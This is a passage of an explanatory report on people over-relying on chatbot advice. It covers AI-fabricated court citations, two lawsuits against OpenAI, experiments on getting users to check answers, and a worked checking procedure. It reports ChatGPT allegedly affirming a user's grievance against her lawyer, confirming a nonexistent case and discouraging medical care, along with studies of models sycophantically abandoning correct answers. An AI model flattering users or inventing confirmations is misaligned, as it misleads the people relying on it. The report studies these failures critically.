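Self-represented litigants appear to be responsible for most of them. In an April 2026 version of the database, they account for 35 of the 50 most recent decisions (70%), and lawyers account for the other 15. Those 50 decisions cover only about nine days, so the share in the whole database may differ.

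Courts treated lawyers and self-represented litigants differently. Of the 35 self-represented litigants, 25 received a warning, an admonishment or no recorded penalty, though four entries record the dismissal of a case or claim. Courts ordered costs of $35,603 and $55,597 in two of the lawyers' cases. Professional tools were not always safer, as two of the lawyers had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher that owns Westlaw.

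The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Its 2,184 cases would be about 11% of the total if people had used chatbots for 20,000 court documents, but only about 0.1% if they had used them for 2 million.

The count of fabrications is incomplete too. An invented case normally enters the database only if the person filing it fails to catch it, the judge or the other side notices it, and Charlotin finds a decision that mentions it. Many disputes settle before a judge writes a decision. The database held 1,522 cases in April 2026, over 600 more than six months earlier, but that growth could reflect more fabrication, more vigilant judges or both.

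For the same reasons, the 70% share does not show that self-represented people are more careless than lawyers. They may file more AI-written documents, or their opponents may check their filings more closely. Still, many people filed documents without looking up the cases they cited, even though doing so is usually quick.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Court data show that people sued, but seldom what a chatbot told them beforehand. One lawsuit gives much more detail. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over the conduct of a former policyholder, Graciela Dela Torre. The account below comes from the insurer, which has an interest in blaming the chatbot, and most of it is unproven.

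Dela Torre received disability benefits through her employer's insurance until Nippon Life stopped them in November 2021. She sued with the help of lawyers, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, and she gave up all further claims about the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the same claim again.

A year later, on 3 January 2025, she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement because of possible errors and missing evidence. He replied on 7 January that he had made no such errors, that she had signed away her claims and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly said that he was, and that he had dismissed her perspective and avoided responsibility for her dissatisfaction.

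She then fired her lawyers and, according to Nippon Life, asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. The chatbot drafted a motion arguing that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and shown her the full terms too late. She filed it on 22 January, then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. On 13 February the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

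By then she had begun a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer says she filed 44 motions and similar requests in that case, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. It says that they served no legitimate purpose and that she wrote all of them with ChatGPT's help.

One document cited a case, *Carr v. Gateway*, but the volume and page given lead to unrelated employment cases. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it said it knew the case and summarised it. Anyone who had checked the citation by asking ChatGPT would therefore have received a false confirmation.

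Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and assisting an abuse of the courts. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence* reports that Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit. It argued that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but that it predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent the law requires. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is responsible for its own product and knew about the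 conversations through its monitoring systems.

OpenAI can consistently claim that its chatbot is useful and that the chatbot has no intentions, although Kalish accuses the company of contradicting itself. A legal textbook is also useful without intending anything. A stronger objection is that a textbook doesn't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

The court had not ruled on OpenAI's request by 9 October 2026, when Kalish's article appeared. Even a ruling would not establish what ChatGPT told Dela Torre, because at this stage the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. The answer may also depend on which law Nippon Life used. Kalish notes that Illinois has a 1917 law against companies practising law, but Nippon Life relied on an older one written for individuals.

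The strongest evidence of over-reliance in this story comes from public documents. The filings are in the court's records, and the judge did refuse to reopen the case. The account of the private conversation is weaker, because the insurer was not part of it and makes most of its allegations "upon information and belief". The insurer relies partly on the documents' style to infer that ChatGPT wrote them. For example, they have small icons beside the headings that also appear in the chatbot's answers.

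If the account is accurate, Dela Torre already had an answer from a professional who knew her case, which most users lack, and she used the chatbot to overrule it. Her reported question was about the lawyer's manner rather than the law, and the lawyer could have been cold but still right that the case was closed.

She had written to her lawyer about fighting the settlement four days before his reply, so the complaint does not suggest that ChatGPT gave her the idea. The complaint better fits two of the three claims about action bias: that a chatbot endorses what the user already wants, and that it makes acting easier. Nobody knows whether, without ChatGPT, she would have found another lawyer or written the motions herself.

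### A lawsuit over waiting

In a second case, the alleged harm came mainly from doing too little. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that he alleges the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot.

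According to a summary in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. He consulted it for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), he says it told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need a professional only after eight to ten more episodes.

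These are also allegations. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as responding that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. That response does not address whether the chatbot gave the advice. Proof that it did would still leave open whether the advice caused the embolism, or whether the pastor would have seen a doctor sooner without it.

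Winters also says that he followed the chatbot's advice to remain largely immobile. Sitting still for long periods raises the risk of blood clots, so the chatbot may have contributed to his illness as well as delaying its treatment.

Under the checking rule, this decision clearly needed a check, whatever the court decides, because his life was at stake and a doctor could have examined him, which the chatbot could not. But waiting rarely feels like a decision that needs checking. Staying in a recliner for another day involves nothing like the signature and, usually, the fee required to file a lawsuit.

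### What single cases can and cannot show

Unlike a 20-minute experiment, a lawsuit can show how over-reliance develops over weeks or months. If either case gets as far as the exchange of evidence, the full conversations may become public. They would show what the users told ChatGPT, whether it advised them to ask somebody else, and whether its answers changed when they objected. A judge or jury might also decide what caused the harm, though only for the person in that case.

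Two cases cannot show how common such harm is, because people sue when things go badly, and someone whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital has no reason to sue. Having one case of each kind is also not evidence that chatbots push people towards acting and waiting equally often.

Court records also reveal the harm from hopeless lawsuits much more readily than the harm from good lawsuits that were never filed. Dela Torre's filings gave Nippon Life legal bills and a reason to complain. If a chatbot had wrongly told her to accept an unfair refusal of benefits, the insurer would have saved money and she might never have learned of the mistake. If a chatbot talked 100 people into hopeless lawsuits and another 100 out of good ones, only the first group would appear in the federal data as new cases.

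## Experiments on getting people to check answers

Many people skip even quick checks, such as looking up a case before citing it in court. Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to check a chatbot's answers, including on-screen warnings and designs that make people think before they see a reply.

A fall in over-reliance does not by itself mean that a method has worked. People's judgement improves only if the gap widens between how often they follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose a homeowner follows 90% of a chatbot's right answers about his bathroom and 80% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. If 90 of the next 100 answers are right, he acts on two fewer wrong answers (10 × 0.2) but rejects 18 more right ones (90 × 0.2). The gap is still 10 points, so he has become more suspicious but no better at telling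 right answers from wrong ones.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three invented cases, then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

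The paper's title overstates this result. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.15, half the usual figure in earlier advice experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds that a student changed diagnosis or more than doubled them. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, the trial cannot show whether the warning helped students tell right advice from wrong.

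A warning improved judgement on one task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the experiment, 400 online workers in the United States answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. About half the advice was good and half was bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the user's full situation.

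On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than people who didn't. On the jellybean jars, they gave the advice less weight but were no better at judging when to use it. One possible reason is that a reminder to check helps little when people have no good way to check. They could test an argument by rereading the logic question, but they couldn't count 856 jellybeans in a photograph.

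The benefit on the logic questions was too small to produce a significant difference in final scores. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day, which a ten-minute experiment cannot test. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a smaller study, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about disclaimers, but it relied on self-reported ratings from 52 mostly young and highly educated people and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

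### Warnings about particular weaknesses

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service assistant. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, warning people that AI was an unreliable source lowered their trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

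Warnings about where a system tends to fail look more promising. The review cites a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such warnings helped people catch errors on three kinds of task. A homeowner, for example, might be told that the chatbot is often wrong about regional prices, so he would know which part of a long answer to check. But none of the reviewed studies compared a risky topic with a safer one in the same experiment, so they don't show that people check a claim about contract law more carefully because they know chatbots often get the law wrong.

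Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most of these experiments record only whether people followed the answer. Someone may reject a wrong answer because they found the error, felt uneasy, or dislike chatbots. These experiments count all three cases as successes, even though only the first involves checking.

Companies may hope that a warning makes customers responsible for checking a chatbot's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Companies may also advertise the same chatbot as reliable, which could cancel the warning's effect.

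Training is a more thorough form of warning. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions did not. The course did not fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

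### Making it easier to check

If people skip checking because it takes too long, making it quicker should help. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 did not visit any.

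People were more likely to look elsewhere if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference. Thinking a question was too hard for the chatbot did little to improve people's judgement, because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Everyone in the experiment had the search button, so it did not measure how much worse people would have done without it. The questions also made web search look less useful than it often is. The researchers chose questions that confuse chatbots because online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common search results. One question asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many websites credit a better-known 2006 study of Asian elephants.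 A participant who looked this up could easily have found a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. A homeowner who reads the official page on cancelling a contract is less likely to have that problem.

Participants who consulted other AI sources more than their peers got more questions right, but this finding also calls for caution. Individual participants did no better on the questions where they used these sources more than usual, so the people who turned to a second AI may simply have been better at this kind of question.

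Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" The warmth did not affect how often people checked answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one. The researchers emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

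### Putting the evidence beside the answer

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier still by putting the evidence in the same window as the answer. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for how certain it was. Participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or "do more research".

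Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. In earlier studies, people clicked on links to sources 10% to 28% of the time. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points, compared with about 13 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment with reasoning questions.

Some of that difference must come from the task. Choosing more research took participants no effort, whereas a homeowner who wants a second quote has to phone another builder. Warren and colleagues also gave all participants the documents, so they could not measure how much the documents helped. They told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable, which people seldom know about a web page. Without named sources, some participants judged documents by their style and trusted those with statistics, which false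 claims can also contain.

### Sources and expressions of doubt

Links are the more common way to provide evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of sources and explanations separately. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

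Participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' good reputation may have mattered more than their content. If so, the benefit would be unreliable, because a chatbot can cite a reputable page that contradicts its answer.

Reading the sources seems to help. In a smaller part of the same research, participants thought aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. One question concerned a Go board with one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Across the sessions, people checked sources 30 times. In seven cases they reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in four they still agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer. These numbers are small, and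 people who check sources may be more careful anyway.

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and another group of colleagues, participants relied less on an AI search tool's answers to medical questions when the answers expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…". But Yazan and colleagues note that participants with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it, even though they could consult other sources.

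Expressions of doubt help people judge a chatbot's answers only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. People then became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Bo and colleagues had less success when they shaded in red the words GPT-4o had been least likely to choose. On the logic questions, people rejected more of the wrong advice. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that change could be due to chance. On the jar questions, they became less willing to adopt good advice in full. How likely the model was to choose a word may have little to do with whether its conclusion is true.

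### Explanations

An explanation could help people find a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning or make a wrong answer more convincing. Warren and colleagues tested this by randomly giving each participant one of three kinds of text below the verdict. The same experiment appears in Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

| Text below the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the documents |
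|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict and certainty again | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's level of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could easily be due to chance, and the gap between right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 points in every group. The explanations therefore had no detectable effect on judgement, but people who received them read less of the evidence. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation. Others found the explanations of its certainty contradictory.

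The explanations did not clearly increase reliance on wrong answers here, unlike in the 2025 experiment. Warren and colleagues think having the documents at hand protected people. That is plausible, since an explanation that misrepresents a document is easy to catch when the document is on the same screen. To confirm this, researchers would need to test the same explanations without the documents.

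### Chatbots that ask questions first

Chatbots often give bad advice because users leave out facts that matter, so a chatbot that asks questions should make fewer mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these questions also affect how carefully people read the answer. The researchers gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a flat, buying a car or planning a trip to New York. Each task had three firm requirements. For half the participants, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before it proposed a plan.

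Each person received three plans, two of which broke one of the requirements. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether the user would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it, then recommended a lock that suited the answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
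| Plans with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The gap between correct and faulty plans rose only from 22 to 24 points, so the questions made people more willing to accept plans in general but not noticeably better or worse at spotting the faulty ones.

Part of the increase arose because, without questions, the chatbot guessed what people preferred, which gave them more reasons to ask for changes unrelated to the error. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the error, people left it unchanged 66% of the time after questions and 57% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on error-spotting is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

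After the chatbot's questions, people overlooked errors more often in the parts of the plan it had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They also described errors in those parts less often when they requested changes (23% against 37%). A homeowner who has just told a chatbot what kind of shower he wants may be so pleased to see it in the plan that he doesn't notice it exceeds his budget.

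The experiment fixed the number of errors, so it doesn't measure the main benefit of asking questions, which is preventing errors. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would accept fewer faulty plans overall if asking questions prevented more than a quarter of them (1 − 0.39 / 0.52). That seems achievable for legal questions, where the answer often depends on a fact the user hasn't mentioned.

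Even these errors were relatively easy to find because the requirements stayed on the screen. In a pilot study, 6 of 21 people noticed that the plan broke a requirement, but only one noticed a fact that contradicted the plan's source. Zheng and colleagues left such factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people would have caught them.

### Making people think before they see the answer

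"Cognitive forcing" means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they can take its advice, for example by making them commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 on decisions about nutrition and found that such designs could reduce over-reliance. Zheng and colleagues note that people tend to like them less.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice is not enough to make people judge the advice well. All the participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, including those who received ordinary advice. On the logic questions, 36.0% of their first answers and 46.1% of their final answers were right. If they had always known whether to trust themselves or the chatbot, they would have got 62.1% right. The experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without answering first, because no group skipped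 this step.

It did test another form of forcing, in which the chatbot gave its reasoning but not its conclusion. For the jars, the chatbot gave the steps of the estimate and left the final calculation to the participant. People then rejected more of the bad advice on both tasks. But on the jars they also ignored more of the good advice, perhaps because those who were happy with their own guess didn't bother to do the calculation.

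This version also took people significantly longer. That is a serious drawback for daily use, because the delay applies to every answer, including the many not worth checking.

### A month of help with judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at MIT studied a chatbot as the checker, rather than as the source of answers to be checked. They asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks.

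In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of that decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

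Both measurements behind the second figure were taken just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as relative to before the study. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues accept that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain at least part of the larger drop. They also had no group that judged the news for a month without AI, so people may have grown tired of the study. The evidence that the chatbot damaged people's skills is therefore weak, though the chatbot clearly didn't improve them. About a quarter of participants nevertheless felt that they were getting better, according to MIT News.

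The researchers suggest that chatbots should ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. In their data, guiding questions were associated with higher accuracy before the chatbot's help, and giving the answer at the start was associated with lower accuracy. But the chatbot was responding to what people had already said, so it may have corrected some people immediately because they were wrong and asked others questions because they were doing well. A fair test would assign the two styles at random.

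### What this suggests about using a chatbot as a check

The MIT results suggest that a chatbot with web search can be a good check on another source. People who had misjudged an item changed their minds in 81% of conversations, while those who had been right kept their answer 99% of the time.

However, the chatbot was always right in these conversations, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. If they had kept those items, the chatbot, which was instructed to be persuasive, would have argued for the wrong answer on about one item in nine. The experiment did not test how many people would have resisted. If people had given in as readily as they did when the chatbot was right, it would have talked them out of correct judgements.

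The study also leaves open whether one chatbot can usefully check another, since both may rely on the same outdated page. A chatbot may help the homeowner check a builder's claim that there is no right to cancel, but agreement between two chatbots is less reassuring.

Losing a skill matters more to some people than to others. Somebody who reads the news every day needs to recognise a fake without help, but a homeowner who renovates one bathroom in his life loses little if he never learns to judge a builder's quote.

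### Realistic decisions and quizzes

None of these experiments studied people making decisions they would have faced anyway, and Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies are rare. The experiment on clarifying questions comes closest to everyday life because its plans used real products, hotels and restaurants, but participants did not have to live in the flat or pay for the car. They also knew they were there to evaluate the plans, which probably made them more alert than an ordinary user.

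General warnings and training were tested on medical cases, where the participants had relevant knowledge but the patients were invented. Support for showing evidence beside the answer comes from real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, though participants decided only whether the AI's verdict was ready to publish. Cognitive forcing was first tested on nutrition decisions and later on logic questions and jars of beans. The results on warm chatbots and web search come from trivia questions, and the evidence that payment and immediate feedback improve judgement comes from Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles.

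The most encouraging results come from the more artificial tasks, such as logic questions and fact-checks. These have a right answer that a participant can find within minutes, so a reminder or a document has a good chance of helping. A homeowner asking "Should I sign?" has no answer he can look up, and he might need several days and another builder's visit to check what the chatbot told him. He has far more money at stake than any participant, but that may not be enough to make him check, since people in the UK AI Security Institute's trial reported following consequential personal advice about as often as trivial advice.

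## How to check an answer before acting on it

Even a question like "Should I cancel this contract?" usually depends on one or two facts that a homeowner can check. The procedure below has six steps, some much better supported than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down your own estimate before asking | Experiments, mostly on multiple-choice decisions |
| 2. Pick out the one or two facts on which the decision turns | Reasoning alone |
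| 3. Decide how much checking they deserve, by the stakes and by how easily you could undo the decision | Reasoning alone |
| 4. Check each fact against a source independent of the chatbot | Accuracy tests |
| 5. Ask what happens if you wait or do nothing | Reasoning alone |
| 6. Put the question again from the opposite side | Tests of how models answer, not of how people decide |

In this invented example, a homeowner in England signs a £12,000 contract for a fitted kitchen when a salesman visits his home, and pays a £3,000 deposit. Four days later he shows the contract to a chatbot, which replies that a fair price is £9,000, that he has 14 days to cancel, and that he should cancel now.

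### Your own estimate and the facts that matter

Before asking the chatbot, the homeowner should write down what he thinks the kitchen is worth. He might write £11,000 because a neighbour paid about that last year. If he sees the chatbot's £9,000 first, he may forget that he had a reason to expect more. Experiments on cognitive forcing support this step, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of over-reliance used multiple-choice decisions with a right answer. Deciding whether to cancel a contract is less clear-cut.

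The homeowner should also avoid telling the chatbot his own estimate of £11,000. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested models on questions from simulated students. When a student mentioned an answer, models changed their answers on as many as 10% to 20% of questions, usually to one the student had suggested. If the chatbot agrees with the homeowner's estimate after he reveals it, that is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

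To find the claims that matter, he can ask of each one in the reply whether he would still cancel if it were false. If the kitchen is worth £12,000, he has no reason to cancel. If he has no right to cancel, he could lose his deposit. The chatbot's remarks about worktops don't affect the decision, so he can ignore them.

In the checking rule, the loss L from a mistake is small when the mistake is easy to undo. Suppose a customer is deciding whether to cancel a contract. He can keep it today and still cancel next week, but if he cancels and turns out to have no right to, the firm may keep his £3,000. His right to cancel therefore deserves the more careful check.

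### Checking the price and the right to cancel

The best check on the price is to get two written quotes from other firms for the same job, with the units, worktop, appliances, fitting and VAT listed separately. The chatbot's £9,000 may leave some of these out. In the benchmark of Japanese renovation prices, the highest figure in a single answer was often ten times the lowest.

The homeowner should check his right to cancel in the contract first, and then read the law behind it. The law firm FSP's *Change of heart* explains that UK regulations from 2013 let consumers cancel contracts made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. The right does not cover goods made to the consumer's specifications. Suppose his contract gives him 14 days from signing, with the same exception. Most of his cupboards are standard sizes, but the kitchen firm will cut the worktop and two cupboards to fit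 his room. The chatbot's answer of 14 days is right for many contracts, but it may be wrong for his because of these made-to-measure parts.

A consumer bought a fitted kitchen from the German company Möbel Kraft at a trade fair, then changed their mind and refused delivery. According to the blog post *Non existence of right of withdrawal* (2020), the company sued, although it had not yet started making the parts. In *Möbel Kraft GmbH & Co. KG v ML* (2020), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that the exception to the right of withdrawal applies even before production starts, as the law firm Marx Van Ranst Vermeersch & Partners' *Consumer's Right To Renounce* (2021) explains. Somebody could easily get this wrong, because it may seem obvious that a customer can still withdraw at that stage. The UK regulations are based on the same EU directive.

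A later EU ruling favours the customer. Agence Europe's *A consumer who has withdrawn from an off-premises contract is exempt* describes a German who had his house rewired by a company that had not told him about his right to withdraw. The court ruled in May 2023 that such a customer may owe nothing, even after the work is finished. However, UK courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, so a chatbot that relied on this one would be giving an English homeowner foreign law.

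### Cancelling now or waiting a week

Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance that he is overpaying by £2,000 and a 50% chance that the price is fair. He also thinks there is a 40% chance that he has a right to cancel. If he cancels without that right, he loses the deposit. Checking the price and his right to cancel would take a week and £100 worth of his time.

| Choice | Average saving on the price | Average cost | Result |
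|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the contract without checking | £0 | £0 | No change |
| Cancel now | 0.5 × £2,000 = £1,000 | 0.6 × £3,000 = £1,800 | £800 worse off |
| Wait a week, then cancel only if the price is too high and he has the right | 0.5 × 0.4 × £2,000 = £400 | £100 | £300 better off |

Waiting is the best choice here, even though the chatbot may well be right about the price. Cancelling at once would be better only if he were more than 95% sure of his right to cancel. At exactly 95%, both choices leave him £850 better off on average.

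How long he can spend checking depends on the deadline. He has ten days left, so he can take a week. With three days left, he would have to check his right to cancel first and do without the extra quotes. He should also ask when the firm will order the materials, since cancelling may cost more after that. In other situations, such as when someone has chest pain, waiting to compare sources is dangerous.

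Suppose he waits and gets two quotes. One is £9,900 for everything. The other is £8,500 without appliances, which would add £1,600 and bring the total to £10,100. He is overpaying by about £2,000, less than the chatbot said but still a lot.

### Asking from the other side

He can now open a new chat and write as the kitchen firm: "A customer wants to cancel a kitchen that we are partly making to measure. Do we have to return the deposit?" This wording may prompt the chatbot to mention the exception. If the two chats give different facts, he can check the ones that differ. If they give the same facts but each recommends what the person asking would like to hear, he should give the recommendation little weight.

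A new chat matters because models respond differently to an objection raised within the same conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when both answers appeared together. He could therefore also present his case and the firm's side by side, without saying which is his. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a related technique, in which the user asks whether each possible answer is true or false, starting afresh each time. An earlier research team speculated that this had helped people find a model's weaknesses.

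### Why "are you sure?" is weak evidence

Asking "are you sure?" gives the chatbot no new information, but it often changes the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the question made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. Some changes like these are corrections, so the 46% figure doesn't show whether asking helps.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-4B, a small model, which got 660 right. Lee then told it, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and allowed it a long reply. The model dropped 13.6% of its right answers (about 90) and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones (about 147), a net gain of 57 right answers.

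A user who treated an unchanged answer as confirmed would still often be wrong. About 570 right answers and up to 193 wrong ones stayed the same after the challenge, so an unchanged answer was right about 75% of the time, compared with 66% before the challenge. An unchanged answer is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, but not enough to risk a £3,000 deposit on.

Challenging a model can also make its answers worse on average. If c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it drops, a challenge helps only when its first answers are right less often than

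c / (c + k) = 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136) = 0.76

At the same rates, a model that started with 90% right would gain 4.3 percentage points and lose 12.2. But the rates vary with the questions. On school science questions, Qwen3-4B started with 85.9% right, lost only 3.6% of its right answers and gained 3.9 points overall. When Lee limited replies on the original questions to a few sentences, the model corrected only 12.3% of its errors. Asking a chatbot to work through the problem again is therefore better than asking it for a yes or no.

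Larger models also differ in how they respond to being challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged several leading models on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated and corrected itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work, and when users stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A changed answer therefore deserves little trust if the model shows no new work.

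On factual questions, asking again may do almost nothing. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested 81 wrong answers that a small model had already repeated once. Asking several more times fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, but a user who already has the right answer doesn't need to ask the chatbot. In a related test, by the study's main scoring method, one retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer and at most 12% if it did not. So it would be better for the homeowner to paste in the cancellation clause itself than a general page about consumer rights.

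In March 2026, ChatGPT told the journalist Jenkin that the UK's compensation scheme protected savings up to £85,000, although the limit had risen to £120,000 three months earlier (*Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*). He asked again and got the same figure. ChatGPT corrected itself and linked to the scheme's website only when he asked for the source. This was a single conversation, but asking for a source at least gives the user something to check.

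Suggesting an answer is riskier still. In tests of three small models, Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that gave that answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. If the homeowner asks "Isn't £12,000 normal?", a yes is very weak evidence that the price is normal.

### What repeated runs reveal

The homeowner could instead ask the same question in five new chats. If the prices range from £7,000 to £15,000, he has learned that he can't rely on the chatbot for the local price. If all five are close to £9,000, they may still be too low because they all leave out the appliances.

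*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, in runs of 50 answers each. Answers that agreed more were more likely to be right, but the link was weak. On the science questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of runs, and in those runs the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to how often today's chatbots are wrong when their answers agree.

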